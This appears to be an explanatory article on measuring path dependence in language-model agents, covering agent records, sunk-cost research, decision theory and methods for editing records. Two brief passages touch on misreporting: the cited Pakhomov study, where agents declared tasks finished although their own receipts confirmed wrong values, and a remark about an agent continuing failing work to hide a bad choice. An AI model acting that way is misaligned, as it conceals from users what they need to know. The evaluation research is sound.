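# Path Dependence in Language-Model Agents: Measuring How Earlier Choices Shape Later Ones

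## What an agent carries forward from one step to the next

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model work on it with tools, such as by running commands, editing files or querying a database. The model works in many small steps. Before each one, the program gives it a record of the steps so far, which can change what it does next. An agent shows path dependence when the route it took changes a later choice or the final result, even though the facts relevant to the decision are the same. Measuring this is useful to people who build or evaluate agents because a run can last for hours, and a doubtful choice from the first minutes may stay in the record until the end.

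### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool request, the program runs the command, appends both the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

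The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change as the agent works. Codex also keeps its requests stateless, so each one contains the full conversation and doesn't rely on a copy stored on the server. Any information the model has about its earlier steps must therefore be included in the prompt again at every step.

Codex usually adds to that prompt rather than rewriting it. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. Bolin explains that when the working folder changes during a task, Codex appends a message with the new folder and keeps the old message. The prompt therefore contains both the outdated information and its replacement.

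The record is everything the program shows the model about the past: messages, actions, tool results, notes and reasoning. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) points out that the model's own reasoning accumulates in the record along with tool results and user messages. Codex tags messages by role, using "assistant" for the model's own, so the record shows who wrote what as well as what happened.

Long tasks eventually overflow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the record of earlier steps with a shorter version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises its history, keeping architectural decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. Some agents also write notes to a file and read them again after a reset. Most long tasks would be impossible without these methods,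 but they could easily preserve a decision while losing the test result that would have cast doubt on it.

### Record, world and chance

Suppose a shop asks an agent to build software for tracking orders. The agent can store the data in a relational database, which uses tables linked by shared keys, or in a document database, which keeps each order as one self-contained entry. Either would work. The agent chooses the document database, writes a paragraph explaining why, creates the database and loads two years of orders. Thirty steps later, the shop asks for a monthly report by customer and supplier, which linked tables would make easy. The agent keeps the document database and writes an awkward workaround to produce the report.

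The agent may have stayed with documents because of the record in its prompt. That record still includes the paragraph in favour of documents, labelled as the model's own, followed by thirty steps of work that assume that choice. If someone deleted those passages but left the database unchanged, the agent's next action might be different.

The early choice also persists in the world, meaning the state outside the model that the agent's actions have changed. The orders are now stored in a document database, and dozens of files contain code written for it. A new agent with an empty record would find the same database and have to do the same work to replace it.

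Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, describe an agent paused in mid-task as a pair, a record *R* and a world *W*. The model sees only *R* and learns about *W* through tool results, so *R* may describe *W* incorrectly. Correcting a mistake in one does not correct it in the other. In one of the paper's two test environments, agents look up values and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, but in 393 of the finished runs the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. In the other environment, which simulates everyday applications, all 72 successful writes had the effect stated in the record. The paper does not offer these figures as estimates for agents in ordinary use, and the difference between the environments suggests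 that the rate of such errors depends heavily on the task. The figures do show that a record can look correct while the world contains an error, even when nobody has arranged the mismatch.

Chance can also affect later steps, although it stores nothing. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software samples from those probabilities. When two options are nearly equally likely, the same prompt can lead to documents in one run and tables in the next. The sampled choice persists because it becomes part of the record and the world, and later steps build on it.

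Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to choose tables or documents at the first step, and then keeps the existing design with probability 0.95 at each of ten later decisions. About 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰) never leave their first design. If each later decision were a fresh coin toss, only about one run in a thousand would never switch. Of the runs that never switch, half end with tables and half with documents, only because of the first draw. Lock-in means that a run settles on one option early and stays with it, so that repeated runs settle on different options.

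The same dependence matters when people rely on an agent to succeed by retrying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, stresses that attempts within one run are not independent, because the model sees the earlier ones when it makes each new attempt. The study measured a pull toward repetition, so a formula that assumes independence will overestimate the chance of success in three tries. Options can also narrow within a single step. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the mean probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its written reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, though good reasoning would produce such a rise as readily as an unlucky early phrase.

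### What counts as path dependence

An early choice can have lasting effects without path dependence in the sense defined above, and sticking with that choice is often reasonable. If replacing the document database would take a week, an agent that keeps it for that reason is responding to a fact about the present.

Detecting path dependence requires comparing agents that face the same situation but have different records of the past. For example, two copies of an agent might be given the same document database and code, and the same facts about them, but only one is given a record of having argued for a document database. If that copy keeps the database more often, the difference is path dependence. The model draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution *p*(*a* | *R*), where *R* is the agent's record. Path dependence is then a difference between *p*(*a* | *R*) and *p*(*a* | *R*′)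 for a fixed world *W*, where *R* and *R*′ convey the same relevant facts.

In this example the influence is also self-anchoring, which is path dependence caused by the model's own earlier output. Path dependence can have other causes. An agent might reach a different verdict because a user gave it the same five reports in a different order, even if the model's own earlier output had no effect.

"The same relevant facts" is the part of the definition most open to dispute. If the paragraph in which the agent argued for documents contains a good argument, an agent without that paragraph has less relevant information. This is much of the reason a fair test is hard to design.

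The same idea applies to whole runs. An evaluator starts many runs from equivalent points, lets them finish, and compares their end states. An end state is the final answer, artefact or condition of the world that determines a run's score. The central question is whether equivalent starting points lead to different end states, and how large the differences are. The size is easy to neglect, but it matters because sampling alone will make some runs differ. A difference between two groups of runs therefore means little until the evaluator knows how much repeats of the same run differ from each other.

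### The human experiments behind the vocabulary

Much of the language for describing such behaviour comes from experiments on people, and some of those experiments have held up better than others.

"Escalation of commitment" goes back to a 1976 study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Business students played a financial executive who gives $10 million to one of two divisions of a company, sees five years of results, and then divides another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and saw it fail put more into the failing division than students who had inherited the choice. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave Staw's scenario to 365 participants and found no escalation (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. The replication left out a step in which Staw asked participants to justify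 their first choice, and it is unclear whether that matters. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this failure and one mixed result in its entry for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A later preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support.

The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue something because of past spending that can't be recovered and doesn't affect future prospects. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested it at a university theatre, where buyers of season tickets paid either the full $15 or a randomly assigned discount price. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups, but over the last five the groups did not differ significantly. In a questionnaire, 41 of 48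 students would spend the last tenth of a research budget to finish an aeroplane when a competitor already had a better one, while only 10 of 60 would start the same project from nothing. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to a wish not to appear wasteful. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let subjects earn a lottery ticket through effort and then offered to exchange it for a better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket.

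A third finding is that people can come to like an option more after choosing it. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had 225 students rate eight products such as a toaster and a desk lamp, choose one of two as payment, and rate all eight again. When the two had been close in appeal and the students read no further information about them, the rejected product fell by 0.66 points on an eight-point scale and the chosen one rose by 0.26, after correcting for the drift that occurs when ratings are repeated. Students who received a product as a gift, without choosing it, did not come to like it more.

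Chen and Risen (2010) raised a serious objection to this design. Ratings are noisy, and a choice reveals something about preferences that the first rating missed. A student who picks the toaster may have liked it better all along, in which case the second rating only measures that preference more accurately. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with designs that remove this problem and still found a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Almost the same objection applies to agents. A model that picks documents at step one and prefers documents at step thirty may have preferred them from the start, without the first choice influencing the later one.

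These findings can be used to name patterns in a model's behaviour, but not to explain them. Explanations for the human results include embarrassment over waste, protecting one's self-image, and discomfort at holding conflicting beliefs, but a similar pattern in a model is no evidence that anything of the kind causes it. A model may also not show the same pattern. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave a language model a version of Staw's task, and the model allocated slightly less money to a failing division when it had made the first choice itself, the reverse of what Staw's students did.

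### Continuation without a motive

A simpler reason to expect a model to carry on as it began is the way it was trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text by adjusting its weights so that, across an enormous body of writing, it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Text that follows a pattern usually continues it. If the first ten rows of a table begin with a date, the eleventh probably does too, and a page with three spelling mistakes in its opening paragraph probably has more further down. A model that ignored such patterns would predict badly, so training favours models that infer what kind of text they have been given and continue it in the same way.

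In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Developers use it on purpose. Anthropic advises them to put a few varied examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt, because a model follows examples more readily than a long list of rules. An agent's record of its earlier steps can have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it. After thirty steps of writing code for a document database, the record contains thirty examples of what a step in this task looks like. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness. All five models in the study sometimes took an action that their surroundings suggested, such as putting a book on a shelf, without first having an interpretable goal.

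Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply this reasoning to mistakes. They propose that a model trained to predict likely text will make more errors after reading a history full of its own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. When they gave models artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, accuracy on later steps fell as that share rose. This is good evidence that errors in the history lead to further errors, but the link to next-token prediction remains a hypothesis because the experiment varied the history and not the training. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so later training can apparently overcome whatever tendency next-token prediction creates.

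Changing the author of the earlier steps can help distinguish continuation from a motive to be consistent, though less cleanly in language models than in people. If the model is only extending a pattern, thirty steps of another agent's work should influence it about as much as thirty steps of its own, whereas a need to justify itself should make its own work more influential. Staw's inherited investment and Brehm's unchosen gift served this purpose with people. But writers tend to agree with what they wrote a page earlier more than with what someone else wrote, and a good predictor of text would learn that regularity. A model could therefore favour work labelled as its own without having any stake in having been right.

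## When an earlier choice should influence a later one

An agent may have good reason to favour its earlier work, so measuring persistence requires a standard for how much persistence the situation justifies. Under the usual standard in economics, the agent estimates the future benefit of each option still open, subtracts the value of the money, time and computation the option would still require, and takes the option with the highest result. It ignores resources already used, because none of the options can recover them.

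### The forward-looking rule

Suppose an agent is partway through a plan that pays 10 dollars if it succeeds. Finishing would cost another 2 dollars and succeed half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 dollars. Starting again with a different plan for the same 10 dollars would cost 3 dollars and succeed 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 dollars. The agent should switch. If it has already spent *S* dollars, the totals for the whole run are 3 − *S* and 6 − *S*, so the new plan is ahead by 3 dollars whatever *S* is.

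If the current plan would also succeed 90% of the time, finishing it is worth 7 and the agent should stay with it. Both plans are then equally likely to work, and the current one is better only because past work has lowered its remaining cost to 2. At these costs, the agent should switch if the current plan's chance of success is below 80%. Whether an agent persisted too long therefore depends on the plan's chances at the time, which its eventual failure doesn't settle.

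In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), Doody describes someone who buys an opera ticket in advance for $100 and still wants to go on the night, but would never pay the $1,000 that a ticket costs at the door. Without the earlier purchase, this person would stay at home. Going is still not a response to a sunk cost, because the ticket has changed what the evening costs from now on. On Doody's definition, people honour sunk costs when they choose one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have chosen the other if they had not spent the resources. For an agent, "all else" includes the work that remains. An agent with a half-finished program and an agent with an empty folder have different amounts of work left, so a difference between their choices is not evidence that either honours sunk costs.

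### Reasons to keep an earlier decision

An earlier answer can be evidence. Suppose an agent compared two databases at step one by reading documentation that compaction has since removed from the record, so that its verdict may be all that remains of that reading. Assume exactly one option is right, the earlier judgement is right 80% of the time, a fresh one is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the earlier answer are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, a probability of about 63%, so the agent should keep it. If the documentation is still in the record, the earlier verdict adds much less, because a fresh reading uses the same evidence and will tend to repeat the same errors. A later section describes an experiment on advice that uses a Bayesian benchmark of this kind.

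Past spending can be similarly informative when nobody remembers the reasons for it, since whoever approved a large budget may have had good ones. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on human and animal cases, argues that apparent sunk-cost behaviour often isn't a mistake.

Under the forward-looking rule, the work of replacing the shop's document database also counts against the new plan. Other people may have planned around the old design too. If the shop has told its accountant what format the reports will come in, a change takes up the accountant's time even when the new design is slightly better.

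Reconsidering a choice takes effort even when the choice stays the same. The philosopher Michael Bratman based his account of intentions partly on this point in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). An intention settles a question, so a person can stop weighing it and plan the next thing. As Doody summarises the argument, following through on plans helps people reach long-term goals despite temptation, spares them from continually reconsidering their reasons, and makes it easier to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

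Computer scientists turned similar ideas into the belief–desire–intention model, in which a program keeps its current commitments separate from its beliefs and goals. The model leaves open how often the program should reconsider those commitments. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used simulations to compare "bold" agents, which finish the current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because reconsidering took time and rarely revealed anything new. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

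All of these reasons are consistent with the forward-looking rule. Evidence changes the estimated chance of success, and the effort of moving data, the time spent deliberating and the disruption to other people all lie in the future. But these reasons complicate measurement, because two copies of an agent don't have the same relevant facts if only one has seen that the user approved the plan.

### Repair, replan or abandon

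Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, puts most of these costs into one model. Part of a plan breaks, for instance because an airline cancels a flight. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal and perhaps hand it to a person. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the share of the remaining actions that either are broken or depend on a broken one. The three responses have these values:

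- Repairing: *V* − repair cost − loss of quality − σ × changes to the plan
- Replanning: *V* − replanning cost − σ × changes to the plan
- Abandoning: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan available after the disruption, and *W* is the value of the next best use of the agent's effort. The "stability price" σ is the loss each change to the plan causes for the people and systems that rely on it.

Tewari assumes that a repair costs more, loses more quality and changes more of the plan as the damage deepens. Tewari also assumes that a repair never changes more than a new plan would, and that repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than starting afresh. From these assumptions, Tewari proves that the best policy is to repair damage below a threshold depth and replan above it, or abandon the goal if even a new plan is worth less than *W*. The threshold rises with σ, and when σ is high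 enough, repair beats replanning at every depth. With the paper's baseline values for a 30-action plan, the calculated threshold is about 32% of the plan when nobody relies on it (σ = 0) and about 65% when σ is 0.25.

How far a fault spreads depends on the plan's structure. If each of 30 actions depends on the one before, breaking one at random affects 15.5 actions on average, counting the broken one. If the same 30 actions form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. An agent should therefore abandon a strictly serial plan after a smaller initial fault than it would a plan made of separate chains.

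In Tewari's main model, the threshold falls to zero as the effort of replanning falls to zero, provided σ is also zero. The agent should then write a new plan after every disturbance, though if small repairs also take no effort, it may as well make them. The only remaining reason to keep a plan would be that others rely on it. Language models can write a plan in seconds, so this limit isn't far-fetched. But Tewari's model also assumes that a new plan always achieves the best value available. A language model's second plan can easily be worse than its first, particularly if it has lost the findings that shaped the first. In an extension that lets repair and replanning fail, there is still a threshold, but repair becomes more attractive when replanning often fails.

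When disruptions keep coming and every revision takes time or other resources, the best policy also includes periods when the agent keeps a somewhat degraded plan that it would never choose from scratch. It revises the plan only when the mismatch with the situation has grown large enough. To show that an agent is at fault for keeping its plan, an evaluator therefore has to know the resources switching would take, as well as whether the agent would choose differently if it were starting now.

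Tewari ran no experiments with agents, and the paper's numerical checks test only the mathematics. The closest evidence is a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, whose results Tewari compares with the threshold model without fitting any parameters. Methods that repaired an itinerary kept 86–92% of its content, while full replanning kept 57–65%. Full replanning beat the more structured repair method only when several disruptions combined and the strongest language model did the replanning, which is roughly where the threshold model would predict it.

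### Choosing in stages

A weaker standard than the forward-looking rule doesn't say which option is best. It requires only that an agent reach the same choice however it divides up the options on the way. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave this idea several exact forms. They apply to a choice function *f*, which takes a menu of options and returns the chosen ones. In the usual form, for any two menus *A* and *B*,

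*f*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *f*(*f*(*A*) ∪ *f*(*B*)).

The left side is what the agent chooses from all the options at once, and the right side is what it chooses if it first picks from each menu separately and then chooses among those picks.

Picking the cheapest option satisfies the condition, but picking the second cheapest does not, because the result depends on how the options are grouped. For example, an agent that picks the second cheapest of four hosting offers priced at 10, 20, 30 and 40 will choose 20 if it sees them all at once. If it sees the three cheapest first, it picks 20 from those and then picks 40 over 20. If it sees the three most expensive first, it picks 30 and then keeps 30 over 10.

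Any path-independent choice function must also have a simpler property: an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. The second-cheapest rule lacks this property, because it picks 20 from all four offers but picks 30 once the offer at 10 is gone.

An agent can be path-independent without having a single ranking of the options. *Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) restates a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski that any choice function that satisfies Plott's condition and always returns at least one option works like a set of rankings, returning the top option from each. An agent might, for example, always keep both the cheapest offer and the fastest one. If the function must always return exactly one option, all the rankings have to agree, so the agent has a single ranking. If an agent keeps a shortlist and then picks from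 it by some other means, such as chance, the shortlist can satisfy Plott's condition while the final choice still varies between runs.

### Options already turned down

Some agents may have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Slightly improving one option can distinguish this from indifference. An agent that was indifferent between two databases should now prefer the improved one, while an agent that couldn't compare them may still have no preference.

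This leads to a problem with trades. Let A be a document database with daily backups, A− the same database with weekly backups, and B a relational database. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and may trade it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then trade B for A− for the same reason. The agent would then have A−, which it likes less than A, although neither trade went against its preferences.

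Some writers on AI risk have used results about such losses to argue that sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility, which means acting as if every outcome had a numerical value and choosing whatever gives the highest average. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that the results support this conclusion. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent therefore refuses A− and keeps B.

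The rule makes choice depend on history. Suppose two agents have B and are offered A−. The one that has had B from the start may accept, but the one that gave up A to get B must refuse. This violates separability, a principle of dynamic choice theory under which an agent should choose at each point as it would if the decision began there. An evaluator who saw only the present options would count the refusal as a fault, even though it keeps the agent from a bad outcome. The options such an agent has turned down are relevant to its choice, so a fair test has to include them in the record or leave them out for both copies. If compaction produces a summary that keeps "we use B" but drops "we gave up A", the agent would be exposed to the second trade.

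The drawback of this protection is that each option the agent gives up restricts its later choices. After giving up A, it behaves as if it preferred B to A−. With enough such trades, its behaviour could resemble that of an agent with more complete preferences.

### Whether past spending can be a reason

The agent that ends up with A− has suffered what Doody calls diachronic misfortune. Its choices together led to an outcome that is worse, by its own standards, than one it could have reached by choosing differently. The old dispute about sunk costs is over whether it can be rational to let such losses affect present choices.

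The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the tendency to honour sunk costs as useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of people who expect to feel lazy on the day of a Saturday concert. They can buy a ticket on Friday, knowing that the payment will push them to go, and can show the ticket to a doubtful friend as proof that they will come. As Doody notes, such an argument gives a reason to have the tendency, but it doesn't show that the payment is itself a reason to go once Saturday arrives.

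Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) makes a more direct case for letting earlier choices influence later ones. A later action can't change past events, but it can change their significance. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), people who see that others made great sacrifices for a worthwhile goal may want those sacrifices not to have been in vain, and finishing the work satisfies that wish. Liu's *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (2024) takes up the related idea that people can salvage bad episodes in their own lives.

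Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) says that Kelly makes several interesting points but does nothing to excuse the managers of the Boston Red Sox baseball team, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify a $5 million salary. The post adds that Kelly is less interested in defending the honouring of sunk costs in the strict sense than in defending actions that people usually describe that way.

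Doody offers a different defence, based on reputation. Someone who buys an opera ticket and then stays at home reveals that they either took a gamble that failed or changed their mind. Someone who goes can hide this, because nobody else knows how they feel about opera. But someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip on which it never rains feels no pressure to wear it, because everyone can see the weather. Doody argues that Arkes and Blumer's explanation, that people wish not to appear wasteful, does not easily fit the raincoat case, since leaving the coat in the bag looks wasteful too. In Doody's account, people depend on others choosing them as partners, so they have come to value appearing consistent and successful for its own sake. Someone with that desire can reasonably act on it.

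An obvious objection is that the reason to go to the opera is then reputation, not the money already spent. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be rational to go, but because of the explosion and not the $100. Doody answers that spending and reputation are much more closely linked, because the earlier purchase is what makes staying at home look like a failure. Doody then borrows a dilemma from Kelly. If honouring sunk costs means caring only about the spending itself, hardly anyone does it. If it also covers ordinary cases such as the opera, where people care about appearances or about redeeming a loss, it isn't always irrational.

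Much of the dispute is thus about what the phrase covers. Neither Kelly nor Doody needs to claim that spent resources matter independently of what a person cares about. Doody also concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money. An agent working on an assigned task is in a similar position, because its user sets the goal. If the user wants to complete the project of a colleague who has died, that wish is part of the goal, and the agent should act on it. An agent's concern for its own reputation is much harder to defend, because an agent that continued failing work to hide a bad choice would be concealing what its user needs to know.

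For an agent with a clear goal, the forward-looking rule is the right default, but past spending can lead the agent to break it by carrying on too long or by quitting too early. Doody cites experiments by Chip Heath in which people abandoned projects *because* of what they had already spent. Suppose someone buys a house to renovate and resell, and the market then falls so far that the sale can't cover the total cost. People tend to sell such a house as it stands, even when finishing the renovation would lose them less money. A later section on past spending in language models therefore treats both quitting too early and carrying on too long as sunk-cost errors.

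## How to isolate the effect of an earlier choice

To test whether an earlier choice affects a later one, an evaluator can stop an agent mid-task, make copies whose records differ only in that choice, and let them all finish. This is impossible with people, who can't return to the moment before a decision and forget what they decided. A model's only memory of the task is its prompt, so editing the record and restoring the task environment removes the original choice completely.

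### The procedure

1. Freeze a decision point by saving the full record and a snapshot of the world.
2. Decide what the copies must have in common: the relevant facts, the world, and the remaining budget of steps, tokens and money.
3. Change only the earlier choice in the record.
4. Let the model continue from each version of the record, several times.
5. Score the end states with a rule written in advance.
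6. Compare the difference between versions with the noise floor, which is how much outcomes differ between repeats of the same unedited run.

The edits an evaluator can make to an agent's record depend on when the evaluator freezes the agent. Suppose the evaluator freezes the shop's agent just after it has recommended a document database and before it has created anything. The folder is still empty, so the evaluator can leave that recommendation in one copy's record and change it to a table-based database in the other's, and neither record contradicts the folder. Thirty steps later, the folder contains a document database, and the edited record would contradict it. The evaluator would then be measuring how the model handles a false record.

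Restoring a snapshot can fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and colleagues tested their method by applying the same scripted actions to five restored copies and one uninterrupted run, and required all six to end in an identical state with the same score. They did so at all 200 test points in one environment and all 20 in the other. In the second environment, however, the researchers restored the database and the record but not the variables in the agent's Python session, so every copy started with a fresh session.

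Giving both copies the same facts is harder than giving them the same world. If the argument for documents mentions that the shop's orders vary in format, the other copy's record must also include that fact, perhaps in the user's request.

The step limit matters because an edit can change how much work an agent does before it stops. On the grid-filling tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues allowed each continuation 24 steps, and 71% used all of them. That share ranged from 60% to 80% depending on the edit, so part of the measured difference could come from the limit.

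### The effect and its uncertainty

Let *Y*ᵢ(A) be the average score of the continuations from decision point *i* when the record contains choice A, and *Y*ᵢ(B) the average when it contains choice B. With *T* decision points, one per task, the effect is the mean paired difference:

Effect = (1/*T*) Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ(A) − *Y*ᵢ(B)]

The score can measure whether the agent succeeded or which option it ended with. Suppose the shop's agent finishes with a document database in 80% of continuations when its record contains a recommendation for documents, and in 65% when its record contains a recommendation for tables. The effect of the earlier choice at this stage is then 15 percentage points. Anything about the task that favours documents raises both figures, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

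Continuations from the same task tend to resemble one another, so a thousand continuations from ten tasks provide much less evidence about other tasks than a thousand from different tasks would. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole tasks. It draws *T* tasks at random, with replacement, from the *T* in the study, keeps each task's continuations together, and recalculates the effect. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval.

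An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions if choice A helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Counting how often continuations from A and B end differently can reveal these effects, but only when compared with the same count for two unedited runs. If a run succeeds 70% of the time, two independent repeats will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a single edited run that turns failure into success is very weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

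### Randomness at temperature zero

Evaluators often try to remove this noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software samples tokens, to zero. The software should then always pick the most probable token, making repeated runs identical. Runs can still differ, though, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is most probable. These differences depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

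Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They tested three models on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents fix real faults in published software. They ran each model with two agent programs, at temperature zero and at the usual setting, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repeats. The standard deviation between repeats was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and it was no smaller at temperature zero than at the usual setting for any combination of model and program.

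Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs. For one model, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th, still very early in a run of many thousands. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model had to change how a component of the Django web framework lists its pages. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

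Nobody had edited either record, so opposite outcomes like these are part of the noise floor. An evaluator who had changed one word at token 94 and run each version once could easily have concluded that the edit caused the success.

### How many repeats a five-point effect needs

Bjarnason and colleagues also derive the number of repeats a comparison needs. If scores have standard deviation σ between repeats, the difference between two averages of *n* repeats has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for *n* gives:

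*n* ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a five-point effect requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 5)² = 1.4 repeats for each version of the record, which rounds up to two. With the largest σ, 1.8 points, it requires three.

These numbers are small only because each repeat covers 500 tasks. With fewer tasks, less of the noise averages out, and σ grows in proportion to 1/√*T*. On 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting the same effect would take 15 repeats of each version. At a single decision point where the agent succeeds half the time, σ is 50 points, and detecting the effect would take 1,568 continuations of each version. There is therefore good reason to distrust a five-point effect from twenty runs of one scenario.

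Extra repeats can't fully make up for having few tasks. Suppose the true effect averages five points but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited repeats, the average over *T* tasks has a standard error of 20/√*T*, and reducing that to 5/2.8 takes 126 tasks. An edit also has little room to change the score if the agent nearly always succeeds or fails, so Pakhomov and colleagues aimed for tasks on which each model succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time.

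### What each edit changes

Evaluators have several ways to change the earlier choice, and each changes something else as well.

| Edit | Intended difference | What else can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the earlier answer | Whether the model sees what it chose | The record is shorter and may lose information |
| Swap one answer token | Which option the record names | The new answer may contradict the reasoning around it |
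| Replace turns with neutral text | What the model's earlier messages contain | Useful findings disappear, and the text looks unnatural |
| Prefill a history | The whole past | The model might never have written it |
| Change the attribution | Who made the choice | The text may gain or lose authority |
| Reorder the information | Which facts come first | Models favour some positions whatever they contain |

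Hiding an earlier answer tests whether seeing it affects later choices at all, while swapping a token tests whether the model follows whichever option appears in the record. A swap leaves the record's length and layout almost unchanged, but it is convincing only if the surrounding text doesn't reveal the original answer.

Changing the attribution of an earlier choice comes closest to isolating self-anchoring, because the choice itself stays the same. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model no longer favoured a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. Moving the answer from an assistant message to a user message is a poor way to change the attribution. It also changes the text's position and its authority, because models learn in training to treat users' messages as instructions. It is cleaner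 to leave the answer where it is and change only the sentence that says who wrote it.

The position of an option can strongly affect a model's choice when the options are close. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between pairs of options, and each pair appeared in both orders. No model picked the same position both times in any of the 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better. This happened in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off and in 42% of those where the options were equally good by the study's measure. An earlier choice can also have the most influence on close decisions, so an evaluator should show the options in both orders and average the results.

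### Neutral histories and unedited replays

Removing an earlier choice usually shortens the record, which can itself change how a model behaves. To separate the effect of the choice from the effect of length, an evaluator needs a neutral history, a control record of the same structure and length that leaves out the choice. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier answers in conversations with the single word "Acknowledged", and in a second version repeated the word to match the length of each original answer. On the 264 conversations where they could compare both versions, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with the long one. Length therefore explains little of the gain, although they matched word counts rather than token counts, and long repetitions of "Acknowledged" are unusual input for a model.

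Adding neutral text can also affect an agent's results. Pakhomov and colleagues tested a note that contained no guidance but had the same role, position and token count as a useful note. On the grid-filling tasks, it changed the agents' scores by only 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.3. In their environment of everyday applications, a similar note raised one model's success rate by 6.7 points. An evaluator who compared the useful note with no note would have attributed some of that gain to the useful note's content.

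An unedited replay restores a run to the point where the edit would be made and lets the model continue without the edit. It is essential when the evaluator selected runs because they failed. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time by chance, and the evaluator collects its failures, edits an early step in each and runs them again. About half will now succeed even if the edits do nothing.

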